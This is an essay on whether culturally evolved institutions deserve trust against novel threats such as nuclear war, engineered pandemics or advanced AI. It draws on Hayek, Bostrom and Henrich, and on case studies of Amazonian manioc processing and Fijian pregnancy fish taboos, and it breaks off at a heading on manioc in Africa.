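# Cultural evolution's dependence on repeated trials and stable environments

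## How cultural evolution works and why new threats may defeat it

Cultural evolution is the change in a population's beliefs and practices that occurs when people copy some learned practices more than others or when some practices last longer than others. The idea is old, but *Cultural Evolution*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dates the modern field to the 1980s, when books by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1981) and by Boyd and Richerson (1985) gave it a mathematical framework.

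Several political thinkers argue that customs and institutions that have survived a long series of trials contain knowledge that no planner has, and deserve respect even when nobody can explain their purpose. But a practice has only been tested against the dangers its holders faced. Nobody has yet faced an all-out nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI system far more capable than people, and it is unclear why a rule's long success against other dangers should give us much confidence that it will work against these.

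### Variation, selection and transmission

The French philosopher Émile Chartier, quoted in Signal v. Noise's *Against the grain*, concluded that one could say of fishing boats that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". He noted that builders copy every boat from another boat, and that a very bad one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody can copy it.

That remark contains all three parts of the process. Variation arises because builders copy hulls imperfectly and sometimes tinker with them. Selection occurs because some hulls come home more often than others, and transmission occurs when apprentices copy the hulls they find in the harbour. Each voyage is a trial, an occasion on which a practice meets a threat and the result can affect whether people keep, copy or lose the practice. After enough voyages, most boats in the harbour are seaworthy, though no builder needs to know why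 they float so well. Copying a hull, as the apprentice does, is social learning, while a builder who tries out a new keel at his own risk is learning individually.

Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, give the same three requirements in general form and show that none of them requires anything like a gene. In their example, a young hunter decides how long to make his arrows by averaging the lengths used by the three most successful hunters. If those are, say, 70, 76 and 79 centimetres, he cuts his at 75. He hasn't replicated anyone's arrow, but he has inherited a length from a select few. Luck in hunting and sloppy copying keep the lengths varied. If there is a best length and everyone learns this way, then under many conditions the whole community will converge on it without anyone working out the aerodynamics.

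*Do institutions evolve like material technologies?* (Molho, Peña and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants tried to speed up a wheel by sliding weights along its four spokes, and passed their results to the next participant in a chain. The wheels got steadily faster, but the participants' understanding of wheels stayed poor.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. Discover's *Natural Selection Helped Indonesians Find the Perfect Canoe* reports on a study, led by Deborah Rogers, that examined canoe designs over 2,500 to 3,000 years. Functional features changed much more slowly than decoration, as one would expect if altering a working hull was more dangerous than altering a carving. Caution among builders could produce a similar pattern, so the result is consistent with selection but doesn't prove it.

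### Four ways a practice can spread

A practice may have become common in any of four ways, and an observer cannot tell which from the practice alone.

One way cultural practices spread is through group survival. Villages with bad boats lose fishermen and may eventually die out, while villages with good boats grow and found new villages that build the same boats. This process is slow and often brutal, but it closely ties a practice's success to the welfare of the group that has it.

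Imitating the successful works faster and doesn't require anyone to die. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success*, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019). In 1971 the senior men of Irakia, a village in New Guinea, met to discuss their weak pig production and the low prestige that went with it. After long debate, they decided to copy the Fore, a large neighbouring people famous for their pigs. Villagers were to sing, dance and play flutes for the pigs, stop killing those that broke into gardens, and plant more sweet potatoes to feed them. Pig production rose in the short term, but it is not known what happened later or how much the flute playing contributed.

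The flutes matter because imitators copy the whole package and cannot always tell which part produces the benefit. A practice can also spread by copying whether or not it benefits the people who adopt it. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares such traits to a virus. Researchers call it cultural group selection when a practice spreads because groups that have it outlast, outgrow or are imitated by groups that lack it. The term covers both village extinction and the Irakia council, but the evidence that a practice is good for people is rather better in the first case.

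People also improve things on purpose. A builder sees how a hull could be better, changes it, and teaches the new version. Theorists call this guided variation, and *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* explains why it differs from selection. Selection only makes some existing variants more common, so it is limited by the variety available. Guided variation changes the practice itself, and works even where everyone starts out doing the same thing. The metric system, which Chudek and his co-authors cite as a product of deliberate choice, is an extreme case.

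An evolved institution owes its present form more to copying and survival than to anyone's plan, while a designed institution is one that people set up to address a problem they had identified. Most real institutions are mixtures. The more of a rule somebody designed, the weaker the claim that it reflects more knowledge than any planner could have.

Finally, chance can shape traditions. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* traces this idea, called cultural drift, to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's book. If the best boatbuilder in a small village dies of fever before he has trained anyone, his design is lost, and someone else's inferior hull can become the local tradition. Three centuries later, that hull will look as venerable as one that lasted because it worked well at sea, even though it contains no hidden wisdom.

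Scholars disagree about how much selection explains compared with the other routes. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) treats it as an open question whether a mechanism like natural selection can account for how practices improve. If selection explains little, the case for tradition is weak even without new threats.

### From evolution to respect for tradition

The political argument is older than the science of cultural evolution. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke held that nobody can learn the art of government a priori, since it demands "more experience than any person can gain in his whole life", and he urged "infinite caution" on anyone thinking of pulling down an arrangement that had served tolerably for ages. The economist Friedrich Hayek supplied a mechanism in the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). He argued that people took up many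 practices for unrelated reasons or by accident, and that the practices persisted because they helped the groups that had them to prevail over others. In his account, the resulting rules are "the product of the experience of generations", and those who follow them often cannot say what they are for. Hayek limited this claim more tightly than his admirers sometimes suppose. Henrich, writing as a scientist, reaches a similar view and calls humans "horrible at designing institutions from scratch".

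What all three oppose is redesign by reason alone. Hayek's name for the error is constructivist rationalism, the belief that all social institutions are, and ought to be, the product of deliberate design. He traced it to Descartes and complained that it had turned an old presumption in favour of established usages into a presumption against them. The three do not want quite the same thing, however. Burke would repair the old building, and he insisted that inheritance leaves room for improvement. Henrich would keep the trials running. In a passage that Kling, in *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Transmission*, quotes, he proposes that people build "variation and selection systems" in which rival institutions compete, then dump the losers and keep the winners. (Kling, an economist, replies that this already has a name, the market.)

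### The argument in premises

The case for trusting inherited rules therefore rests on past trials. The case against trusting them in the face of new threats starts from the same place:

1. An evolved institution is adapted only to the threats that selected it.
2. Selection needs repeated trials that the population survives, in an environment that stays fairly constant from one trial to the next.
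3. Some threats offer neither the trials nor the constancy.
4. Therefore, against those threats, an evolved institution carries no presumption of fitness: its age and survival give no reason to expect it to work.

The word "only" in premise 1 applies to what selection fitted an institution to do. The institution may still turn out to be useful for something else. A hull shaped by generations of storms may also ride out a kind of wave that no sailor has seen. But the hull's record in storms is not evidence that it will, so its success would be either luck or the result of a fact about waves that someone must establish separately.

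Premise 2 contains several conditions, each with different support. Repetition matters because single results are noisy, so a hunter can have a good day with a bad arrow. The population must survive, though individual carriers may die. When Chartier's bad boats sink with all hands, the losses help the process as long as other boats remain to be copied.

Formal models support the claim that inherited practice loses its value when the world changes too quickly. Chudek and colleagues report that copying others is favoured when learning for oneself is hard and environments fluctuate "a lot, but not too much". If the environment hardly changes, genes can track it and there is no need for culture. If each generation faces dramatically different challenges, what the parents did is not worth copying. These models cover when natural selection favours copying, not how many trials a parliament or a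 court needs.

Institutions may also get fewer useful trials than tools. Molho and colleagues point out that one villager can try a new tool alone, whereas the payoff from following a new rule depends on whether others follow it too. Groups therefore explore fewer variants of rules. A rule's effects also take longer to appear, and people with different interests disagree about whether it worked. Molho and colleagues therefore expect institutions to evolve more slowly and less efficiently than tools, though they argue this from existing research and call for experiments to test it. If they are right, an institution's age is a poor guide to how much it has been tested.

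### Bostrom's version

The best-known statement of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each person would suffer. An endurable risk leaves its victims able to recover or cope. A terminal one kills them or cripples their prospects for good. His examples fill five of the six cells:

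| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

His subject is the last cell, existential risks, which are threats that could kill all of humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. He thinks there were probably no significant risks of this kind before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the impact of a very large asteroid or comet. The first human-made one was the test of the first atomic bomb, because some at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. The nuclear arsenals of the Cold War were a much greater risk, and he lists a badly programmed superintelligence among those still to come.

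The grid also shows where selection can operate. The victims of an endurable disaster are still there to change their ways. If a disaster is terminal but only personal or local, the victims' neighbours may still learn from it. Only a disaster that is both global and terminal leaves no one to learn from it.

Bostrom writes of existential risks, "We have not evolved mechanisms, either biologically or culturally, for managing such risks." He argues that human intuitions and coping strategies come from long experience with hazards such as dangerous animals, hostile tribes, poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, earthquakes, epidemics and the two world wars. Disasters of these types have happened many times, so trial and error shaped attitudes to them. With existential risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", and people cannot necessarily rely on the institutions, moral norms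 or security policies that grew out of other dangers.

This argument is persuasive on the whole, but its list of familiar risks includes both recurring and one-time events. Smallpox came back for centuries, while Chernobyl and Bhopal each happened once. Those two count as familiar only if they are grouped under a broader heading, such as industrial accidents, and the choice of heading then determines how much experience humanity seems to have. A defender of inherited institutions could do the same for a new threat by grouping advanced AI with other dangerous technologies, of which there have been plenty. Whether that is legitimate depends on how much the members of the class have in common. Bostrom allows in a note that people can learn from milder versions of some existential risks; for example, small meteor impacts help them estimate the odds of a large one. But he says that most of the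 serious risks have no precedent.

A planner who faces an unprecedented threat has no trials to learn from either, and Hayek's complaint that no single mind can know the relevant facts applies to new dangers at least as strongly as to old ones. The lack of trials removes the presumption in favour of tradition, but it gives no reason to prefer planning. Bostrom does recommend foresight, preventive action and an international framework, but those recommendations need their own defence, and he also recommends cultivating the "traditions that help democracies prosper". An inherited institution may still succeed against a new threat, but its long survival doesn't settle whether it will.

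To settle it for a particular institution and a particular threat, advanced AI included, one has to ask:

1. How much do the theory's own defenders claim for a rule of this kind?
2. Did selection shape the rule, or did it spread by chance, by fashion or by design?
3. How many trials has it had against threats of this sort?
4. Did the society keep the lessons of those trials, or lose them between one disaster and the next?
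5. Has the world changed faster than the rule? The result may be mismatch, where a practice that suited an earlier environment does harm or no good in the present one, or cultural lag, a delay between a change in technology and the change in law, custom or institutions that it calls for.
6. Is there transfer, meaning that an adaptation to old threats is useful against one it was not selected for?
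7. Where the answers are bad, what can people do before the first trial comes?

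## What Hayek claimed for evolved rules and where he set limits

Hayek defended evolved rules in three volumes on how law grows without a designer. He made two arguments about knowledge. The first, and the only one many readers remember, is that no planner can know enough. It concerns markets and the knowledge that living people have today. The second concerns rules and the knowledge that past generations left in them without noticing. A shortage of past trials weakens only the second argument.

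### Two arguments about knowledge

The market argument starts from the fact that useful knowledge is scattered. Hayek, in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), quotes Adam Smith's remark that each individual "in his local situation" judges far better than any statesman where his capital will do most good. Prices let people benefit from what others know without hearing it from them. If a frost kills half of a coffee crop, the growers know about it, dealers bid for what is left, and a café owner in Leeds who has never heard of the frost buys less coffee because it costs more. This works the first time there is a frost, and it would work even if a parliament had drawn up the whole law of property and contract the year before.

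But the origin of property and contract law still needs explaining. Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, points out that there is no "market as such", only markets within particular sets of rules. Barry (1982) finds the same gap in Hayek, whose account of how order forms under general rules does not by itself explain the rules. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek suggested that a market could develop within general codes of law. In the later *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, as Barry reads him, he relied almost entirely on law that had developed spontaneously.

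After stating the market argument in *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek asks how people acquired such an irreplaceable order. He answers with the inheritance argument, that groups which kept rules of property, honesty and contract prevailed over the rest. According to *Hayek's Implicit Economics*, his later writings treat institutions as "repositories of social learning". On this view, a rule's age counts in its favour because the learning took place over its history.

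An unprecedented threat has no such history, so the objection from missing trials applies to the inheritance argument but not to the market argument. People often switch from one argument to the other, as when a writer defends an old court procedure by pointing to the failures of Soviet planning, which are evidence for the market argument.

Hayek's argument for markets is also weaker when dangers are new. A price responds to a danger only if somebody knows something about it and stands to gain or lose by acting on that knowledge. Few people have local knowledge of a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody can profit from a correct bet that civilisation will end. Hayek calls competition "a procedure of discovery" and says it leads people to respond to novel situations. But firms discover things by trying them and sometimes going bankrupt, which is tolerable only while the failures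 stay small.

### What the rules are adapted to

Hayek states the limits of inherited rules most clearly in a chapter of the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976). The chapter attacks Jeremy Bentham and other utilitarians, who judged conduct by the pleasure and pain it would cause. Hayek objects that nobody can know all the effects of an action, and that people have rules because of this ignorance. If they were omniscient, they could pick the best action each time without rules.

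Hayek then explains how a rule can help people who don't know its effects. Like a knife or a hammer, rules took their present form because it proved useful in a great variety of situations, and nobody needed to foresee a particular use. They work because they "have become adapted to the solution of recurring problem situations". He says knowledge of "the recurrence of certain problem situations or tasks" shaped them, and most of this knowledge exists only as a tendency to act in a certain way when such a situation comes up.

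So recurrence is already in the definition. A few lines later, Hayek adds that the importance people attach to a rule combines how much the effects matter with how often they occur, and that people can rarely assess the two separately. He compares this with biology, where avoiding a rare but lethal event may matter less to a species than avoiding a frequent one that does slight damage.

An invented example shows why. In a region of many villages, theft costs each village without a rule against it 1 per cent of its wealth every year, and each village without a dyke has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of being destroyed by a flood. After a century, a village that tolerates theft is only about 37 per cent as rich as it would otherwise have been, and its neighbours can see the difference. A village without a dyke has about a 90 per cent chance of having had no flood, and it has saved the cost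 of building a dyke. Rules against theft would therefore be found almost everywhere and dykes in rather few places, even though a flood is much worse for a village than theft.

Hayek draws the same conclusion about society. He writes that the rules that have emerged from social evolution may often be adequate to prevent frequent causes of minor disturbances but "not rare causes of its total disruption".

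Hayek here concedes most of what the objection requires. An event that has never happened is the extreme case of a rare event, and he holds that selection gives little weight to rare events even when there are survivors. So the argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's point about catastrophes that leave none.

This is only a hedged remark in a chapter about something else, and Hayek does not say which rules it affects or what anyone should do about it. It is also in tension with his argument five pages earlier that rules of justice work only if people apply them regardless of the consequences they foresee. There he cites the adage *fiat justitia, pereat mundus*, "let justice prevail even if the world perish". The adage is sensible enough as a warning to judges who bend the law for convenience, but it is worse advice when the world might actually perish.

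### Judges, legislators and new problems

The first volume, from 1973, contains a similar limit on what courts can do. People who have grown up with a set of rules can follow them without being able to state them, but this know-how gives "sure guidance only in frequently occurring situations". In more unusual cases they are no longer sure what they may expect of one another, and they turn to a judge. The judge puts the existing rules into words and occasionally supplies a new one to fill a gap.

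Hayek admired the English common law, which judges build up from decided cases, but he thought this gradual process might be too slow to adapt the law to "wholly new circumstances". He also notes that by the time a judge hears a case, the parties have already acted and fallen out. Courts therefore learn about a danger from people it has already harmed who are still able to sue.

Hayek wants legislation less because of novelty than because he thinks judges should not overturn expectations that earlier decisions have created, which makes case law "a sort of one-way street". If a rule turns out to be bad, a legislature can announce a better one in advance and apply it only to the future. He suspects that class interest is the most frequent cause of bad rules. Nearly all judges once came from among masters and landlords, and the rules they made favored these groups over servants and tenants.

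Still, Hayek gives the legislature a role in dealing with new problems. He writes that law could never have fully developed without judges or "even the occasional intervention of a legislator", whether to get it out of a dead end or "to deal with altogether new problems". In the third volume (1979) he repeats that the law will need revision as unforeseen problems arise that the courts cannot handle adequately.

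In the same discussion, Hayek says that neither judges nor legislators can ever foresee all the consequences of a rule they lay down. Only a rule's effects can show whether it is adequate, and people will discover those effects "only by trial and error". So when Hayek turns to legislators to deal with an altogether new problem, they, like judges, have no earlier trials of a rule to learn from. Their advantage over judges is that they can act before anybody has brought a case.

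Hayek's boldest provision for rare dangers is in the third volume, as part of a model constitution in which one elected assembly makes general laws and another directs the government. A free society normally uses coercion only to enforce general rules. But when an enemy threatens, rebellion breaks out or a natural catastrophe requires quick action, Hayek would temporarily turn the spontaneous order into an organisation under command and give somebody "powers of compulsory organization, which normally nobody possesses". He compares society at such a moment to an animal in flight, which may have to suspend even vital functions to escape destruction.

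The danger is that whoever receives such powers will keep them, since emergencies "have always been the pretext" for eroding liberty. Hayek's safeguard is to separate the power to declare an emergency from the power to use it:

1. The lawmaking assembly keeps a standing emergency committee that can meet at short notice.
2. The committee may grant the government limited powers until the whole assembly convenes.
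3. The assembly then decides how far the powers extend and how long they last, and it may restrict or revoke them at any time.
4. When the emergency is over, the assembly confirms or revokes what the government did, and may compensate people who had to submit to it in the general interest.

Hayek designed this institution deliberately, but he could draw on a long history of rulers abusing emergency powers. The emergencies he lists, which are invasion, rebellion and natural catastrophe, have also happened many times. His timetable depends on someone recognising the danger early enough to call the committee and on an assembly surviving to settle the accounts, and neither is safe to assume about an existential risk.

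### Whether the later book keeps the limits

*The Fatal Conceit* is more combative. It grew out of Hayek's 1978 plan for a debate on whether socialism had been a mistake, and it reads like one side of that debate. Hayek says that moral traditions "outstrip the capacities of reason" and enable people to adapt to "problems and circumstances far exceeding our rational capacities". He warns that discarding the traditions behind the market order would doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death.

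Hayek keeps several of his earlier limits. He denies that evolved rules always help their followers survive. He doesn't think long survival makes a tradition good, any more than it gives cockroaches moral value. He accepts that people may criticise and revise inherited rules if they do so piece by piece, and he gives copyright and patents as examples. He mentions emergencies in a parenthesis, saying that common ends can unite a large society only during a temporary danger to all.

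The concession about rare causes of total disruption does not appear in the chapter that sets out the theory. Hayek writes there that all evolution is "a process of continuous adaptation to unforeseeable events", which seems to suggest the opposite. An admirer might quote this to show that inherited rules are exactly what people need when something new happens.

Hayek claims that evolution doesn't need a forecast, not that a population has already adapted to what has not yet happened. An event can be unforeseeable but familiar in kind, as next year's drought is to a farmer. When something new in kind arrives, adaptation begins after the event, as some groups turn out to have coped better than others. The same chapter says that better rules resulted from "continued trial and error" among rival orders, so his argument there depends on repeated trials as much as it did in the earlier volumes.

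Hayek says that an understanding of cultural evolution tends to "shift the benefit of the doubt to established rules" and puts the burden of proof on reformers. But the evolution is what justifies this shift, so a rule should lose the benefit of the doubt where it has never been tested against the danger in question. Hayek doesn't draw this conclusion in the opening chapters of *The Fatal Conceit*, but nothing he says there contradicts it.

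### The dispute over group selection

The argument so far assumes that selection among groups produced the rules. Many of Hayek's critics doubt this, including some who share his politics. *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) collects some of their criticisms, including "fatalistic", "anti-liberal" and "bizarre".

The economist Viktor Vanberg's complaint is partly about method. Hayek had always held that one should explain social facts through the actions of individuals, a principle known as methodological individualism. Explaining a rule by its benefit to the group seems to skip the individuals. Suppose a village prospers if everyone takes a turn on the night watch. Each villager does better still by staying in bed while the others watch, so it is unclear how the practice starts or why it lasts. Vanberg also argued that a group can get stuck with a poor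 rule. When a rule is useful because everyone follows it, as with a clumsy system of weights and measures, nobody gains by switching alone, and the group cannot count on drifting towards a better one.

In *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection* (1987), Steele asks when this selection took place and how one group is supposed to have beaten another. The English constitution developed over centuries, but "there were not thousands of separate Englands", with the failures dying off. Hayek says a successful group can spread its rules through population growth, conquest or imitation, and Steele objects to each. Civilisation depended on cities, but for much of history cities failed to replace their own populations and relied on migrants from the countryside. Conquerors often take up the culture of the conquered, as in Normandy, where the grandchildren of the Scandinavians who seized it spoke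 only Norman French. People who imitate a successful neighbour usually have a theory about why it succeeded, which brings back the conscious judgement that Hayek wanted to do without.

Steele adds that natural selection needs many similar units that copy themselves faithfully. Human societies are few, differ greatly, trade with one another and keep changing from within. A group's success also does not show that everything it carries is beneficial. Successful groups have had fleas, lice and tapeworms, and nobody infers that these must be good for people.

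Two of his points bear directly on new threats. First, selection fits a practice only to the environment in which that selection took place, so any recent change "throws open anew the whole question of adaptiveness". Second, natural selection cannot explain the fitness of a single world order, because there is no population of rival world orders for it to act on. No process like the one that made villages careful has acted on the international system as a whole.

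Steele also argues that Hayek's own remedy of piecemeal reform is incompatible with group selection. If inherited rules are valuable because of how the whole set fits together, a legislator who changes some of them creates a new set that no process has tested. The problem is greatest where Hayek most needs the legislator, because a law against a new kind of problem has no track record and changes the setting in which all the old rules operate.

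Steele proposes instead that rules evolve as the bicycle did. Nobody planned the modern bicycle from scratch, and it embodies more experience than any one designer has. But every change came from someone trying to make a better bicycle, and riders kept the changes that worked. This process is much faster than waiting for whole societies to fail, and it fits the recorded cases better. The essay *The Evolution of the Market* makes the related suggestion that we need to explain the survival of rules "and not of people at all".

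Hodgson (1991), in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Evolution*, defended Hayek against Vanberg's appeal to biology. He argued that the biologists who reject group selection place selection at the level of the gene, not the individual organism. Following them would therefore mean giving up individuals as well as groups as units of selection, and anyone unwilling to do that may accept selection at several levels at once. Hodgson would keep group selection and loosen the methodological rule.

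Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, combines two kinds of selection. Individuals first adopt a practice because it is attractive, useful or easy to copy, which Whitman calls psychological selection. If enough people adopt it, the practice may then affect whether they and their group survive, which he calls environmental selection. For example, villagers have to agree to keep a night watch before it can protect the village. The two kinds of selection can conflict. European women began to have fewer children after industrialisation because smaller families appealed to them, although environmental selection ought to remove a habit of having fewer children.

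Whitman's scheme answers the charge that the account ignores individuals, but not Steele's question about when groups were competing. In *Cultural evolution, group selection and downward causation* (2019), Vanberg still does not accept group selection as a separate force and treats individual actions as the ultimate driving force. How much selection among groups has occurred, and how fast, needs to be measured.

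The scheme also gives one reason to trust old rules less. A rule may have lasted because people like it, in which case its popularity is evidence about those people but little evidence about the dangers around them.

### Why the objection comes from inside the theory

Whitman, one of Hayek's firmest defenders, mainly wanted to clear him of Panglossianism, the belief that whatever has evolved must be for the best. He quotes many of Hayek's disclaimers and then argues that an evolutionary process would need unlimited time to reach the best result, and an environment that stays the same and is not itself altered by the things evolving in it. If the environment changes, adaptation has only the time between one change and the next. Andy Denis, an economist at City University, London, replies that the disclaimers look weaker when read in context, and he ties Hayek's preference for laissez-faire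 to a mistaken theory of group selection.

Hayek's theory therefore depends on recurrence. Hayek himself wrote that rules are adapted to recurring problem situations and may fail against rare causes of total disruption. This dependence remains even if his critics are right about group selection. Whether villages die out, villagers copy a richer neighbour or riders discard a bad brake, something must happen, usually more than once, before the practice improves. Steele's version needs less time, because people can see why a change works and needn't wait for a society to collapse. But then the reason to trust the rule is that somebody understands it, and its age adds little to that reason.

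The objector adds to Hayek's account the claim that some threats don't recur, or leave no one to learn from them. Hayek could accept this and still refuse to hand decisions to planners. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a review of *The Fatal Conceit*, argues that people need to assess their rules by reason if they are to spare society the "hard test of group selection". If failing that test once would be fatal, there is a strong reason to think ahead, even though doing so may go wrong.

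Hayek assigned recurring problems to inherited rules and altogether new ones to the legislature, but he offered no test for telling the two apart. This is hard in practice because every new case resembles some old one, and a common-law judge's job is to find the resemblance. Whether a general rule drawn from old cases suits a new threat depends on the threat, so it cannot be determined from the rule's history.

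## Whether a tradition was selected: food practices that worked and failed abroad

Hayek's argument covers only rules that selection shaped, and food is the easiest place to tell these from rules that are merely old and common. People eat every day, doctors can measure what a bad diet does to them, and people have taken several crops overseas without the customs that made them safe at home. Henrich's best-known examples of adapted traditions are about food.

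### Telling selection from survival

It is circular to infer that a practice is useful because it spread. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich give a genetic example in *The cultural evolution of technology*. On the Micronesian island of Pingelap, a gene that causes a severe vision disorder has spread to roughly 30 per cent of the population. Its carriers had more descendants than other islanders, but not because the gene helped them. They belonged to a chiefly family that survived the aftermath of a typhoon in the 1700s because of its rank. In the same way, a custom can spread because a lucky family or a rich nation happens to practise it.

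Boyd and his co-authors therefore want to explain what a practice does without relying on the fact that it spread. Their example is the hunting bow. People who hunt on foot and have good wood can use a long bow, which doesn't need to bend far. Riders on the Great Plains needed a short bow, and Arctic hunters lacked the right wood for a long one. A short bow bends more sharply and breaks more easily, so these peoples made theirs thin, wide near the middle and backed with sinew, which withstands stretching better than wood does. Plains bowyers glued the sinew on, while the Inuit lashed it, probably because their glues would have failed in cold, damp air. So many details are unlikely to suit local conditions by chance. We can't tell from this fit whether bowyers copied the best shots or understood what they were doing, but Boyd and his co-authors count both as cultural evolution.

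A practice that selection fitted to a threat should pass five tests:

1. Evidence other than its popularity shows how it protects people.
2. Its details suit the threat, and differ where the threat differs.
3. People who follow it suffer less than similar people who don't.
4. Harm came often enough, and soon enough after the act, to affect whom others copied.
5. Luck, taste, common ancestry or plain understanding does not explain the practice just as well.

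Few customs pass all five, and even Henrich's two best cases have gaps.

### Bitter manioc in the Amazon

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that South Americans domesticated. Its bitter varieties release hydrogen cyanide. A large dose makes people ill, generally four to six hours after the meal, and smaller doses over a long period can cause goitre and nerve damage. Even so, most indigenous growers in Amazonia prefer the more toxic kinds, as Wilson and Dufour (2017) note in *Toxic Varieties of Manioc in Amazonia*. Nweke reports in *The Cassava Transformation in Africa* that African farmers who grow bitter manioc say they do so because it resists pests, yields more and keeps better in the ground.

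The Tukanoans of north-west Amazonia make bitter manioc safe through a process that takes about a quarter of a woman's day. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it drops every time. The laborious early stages, up to and including boiling, remove most of it, and nearly all the rest disappears while the mash sits for a few days. Since manioc is a staple, each household repeats the trial hundreds of times a year.

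Henrich uses the final wait in preparing manioc to introduce causal opacity, the condition in which people cannot see why a practice works. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* excerpts the chapter in which he makes this argument for students. Once the bitterness has gone, a cook might reasonably skip the wait. She would have her bread days earlier and see nothing wrong for years. If someone's neck then swelled or leg weakened, she would have little reason to blame the manioc. Her neighbours could not warn her, because the method works so well that they have rarely seen a case of poisoning. Henrich concludes that the step survives because people trust what they inherited more than their own judgement.

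On this view, the practice could improve without anyone understanding it. Some households let the mash stand longer than others, perhaps out of laziness. Their members stay healthier over the years, others copy them because they are doing well, and the longer wait becomes the custom. Nobody observed this happening. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) complains that Henrich does little to make "cultural evolution" less mysterious as an explanation.

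In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin offer a simpler explanation. They point out that the hard work has obvious rewards, since it removes the bitterness and prevents violent sickness. Only the wait still needs explaining, so they asked Dufour whether it changed the taste. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, both of which Tukanoans like, and that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort". Mercier and Morin admit that Tukanoans may have learned to like the flavour because their bread always had it. They propose giving bread made with and without the wait to people from several cultures to see which they prefer.

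If they are right, people remove the last of the cyanide as a by-product of making tastier bread. The custom would still be worth keeping, but it would protect people only while the tasty method was also the safe one. If a new variety made good bread straight after boiling, people could stop waiting without noticing a loss. So manioc processing easily passes the tests of function and fit, but the case for blind selection rests on one step that taste may explain. The LessWrong post *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* goes further and credits the whole process to careful observation and reasoning that people handed down, though it offers no record of that either.

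### Fish taboos in Fiji

The evidence from Fiji is better because researchers traced both the danger and the teaching. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages of 100 to 250 people on Yasawa Island, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of those fish carry ciguatera toxins, which can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. The toxins come from a microscopic organism on the reef and build up along the food chain, reaching dangerous levels in large predators.

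In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent had had fish poisoning at least once, and those affected averaged 2.1 episodes. The worst of the illness lasted about a week. The study's *Electronic Supplementary Information* (2010) describes the symptoms, which include a reversal of hot and cold, so that cool bathwater seems to burn. No villager can tell a toxic fish from a safe one of the same species. Most of the fish are safe, and the villagers regularly eat all of these species, so a permanent ban would deprive them of a lot of food.

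The researchers asked mothers about taboos on 17 foods. For each of the five toxic kinds on the list (rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle), about 87 per cent or more reported a taboo during pregnancy. Fewer than 5 per cent reported one for staples such as yams and cassava. For breastfeeding, when women need more calories, the figure fell from 87 to 52 per cent for shark and from 90 to 30 per cent for turtle, the two least toxic of the five. The taboos seem to fit the threat well, although the researchers admit that they thought of the explanation afterwards.

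To see whether the taboos helped, they took reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and compared each woman with herself at other times:

| Period of a woman's adult life | Chance of fish poisoning per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Pregnant | 4.3% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

The last 28 weeks matter because many women feel too sick to eat any fish in the first three months. After that, any reduction has to come from the taboo, and the rate is still about 30 per cent lower than normal.

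These figures are suggestive, but Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that they do not decisively show that the taboos reduce poisoning. The women were recalling illnesses, sometimes from years before, and their lives change in other ways when they are pregnant. Too few women ignored the taboos for a comparison with those who followed them.

The researchers also asked 44 women how they had learned the taboos. Most named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law, almost a third named elders, and nearly a quarter named *yalewa vuku*, or wise women. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience. When the researchers asked people in two villages who the wise women were, one woman received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as the next, while 111 people received none. Older women and those with a reputation for knowing medicinal plants received more nominations.

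A girl can easily learn the list from her family, but if families were the only source, mistakes would accumulate over generations. Checking it against a respected older woman's list corrects some of them. If eating toxic fish makes women slightly less healthy or less successful as mothers, and so less likely to become wise women, the list should slowly improve even if nobody knows what a toxin is. According to Boyd and colleagues, the women Henrich and Henrich interviewed share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them, so they do not seem to be passing on a theory.

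Still, villagers know that fish can poison them. They call it *ika gaga*, and 43 people could say which fish had last made them ill. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* lists the reefs and species that people elsewhere in the country regard as toxic, and the season in which they distrust one kind of moray eel. In a village with 50 adult women, a rate of 7 per cent means three or four cases among them each year. Somebody could easily have reasoned that a pregnant woman should avoid the fish that make everyone else sick, even though the harm to the baby is hard to see.

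Copying also produced taboos with no apparent use. Between 13 and 37 per cent of the women avoided octopus, freshwater eel or certain other foods in pregnancy. Freshwater eels are not toxic, but islanders think of them as similar to morays. The women who avoided them were also further from the consensus on other foods, probably because they had received a vaguer version of the list and filled the gaps by analogy. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, pregnant women avoid foods including fish, potatoes and peaches, but *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* finds no established link between the forbidden foods and the harms people fear. The existence of a pregnancy taboo is therefore little evidence that it protects anyone.

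### Manioc in Africa

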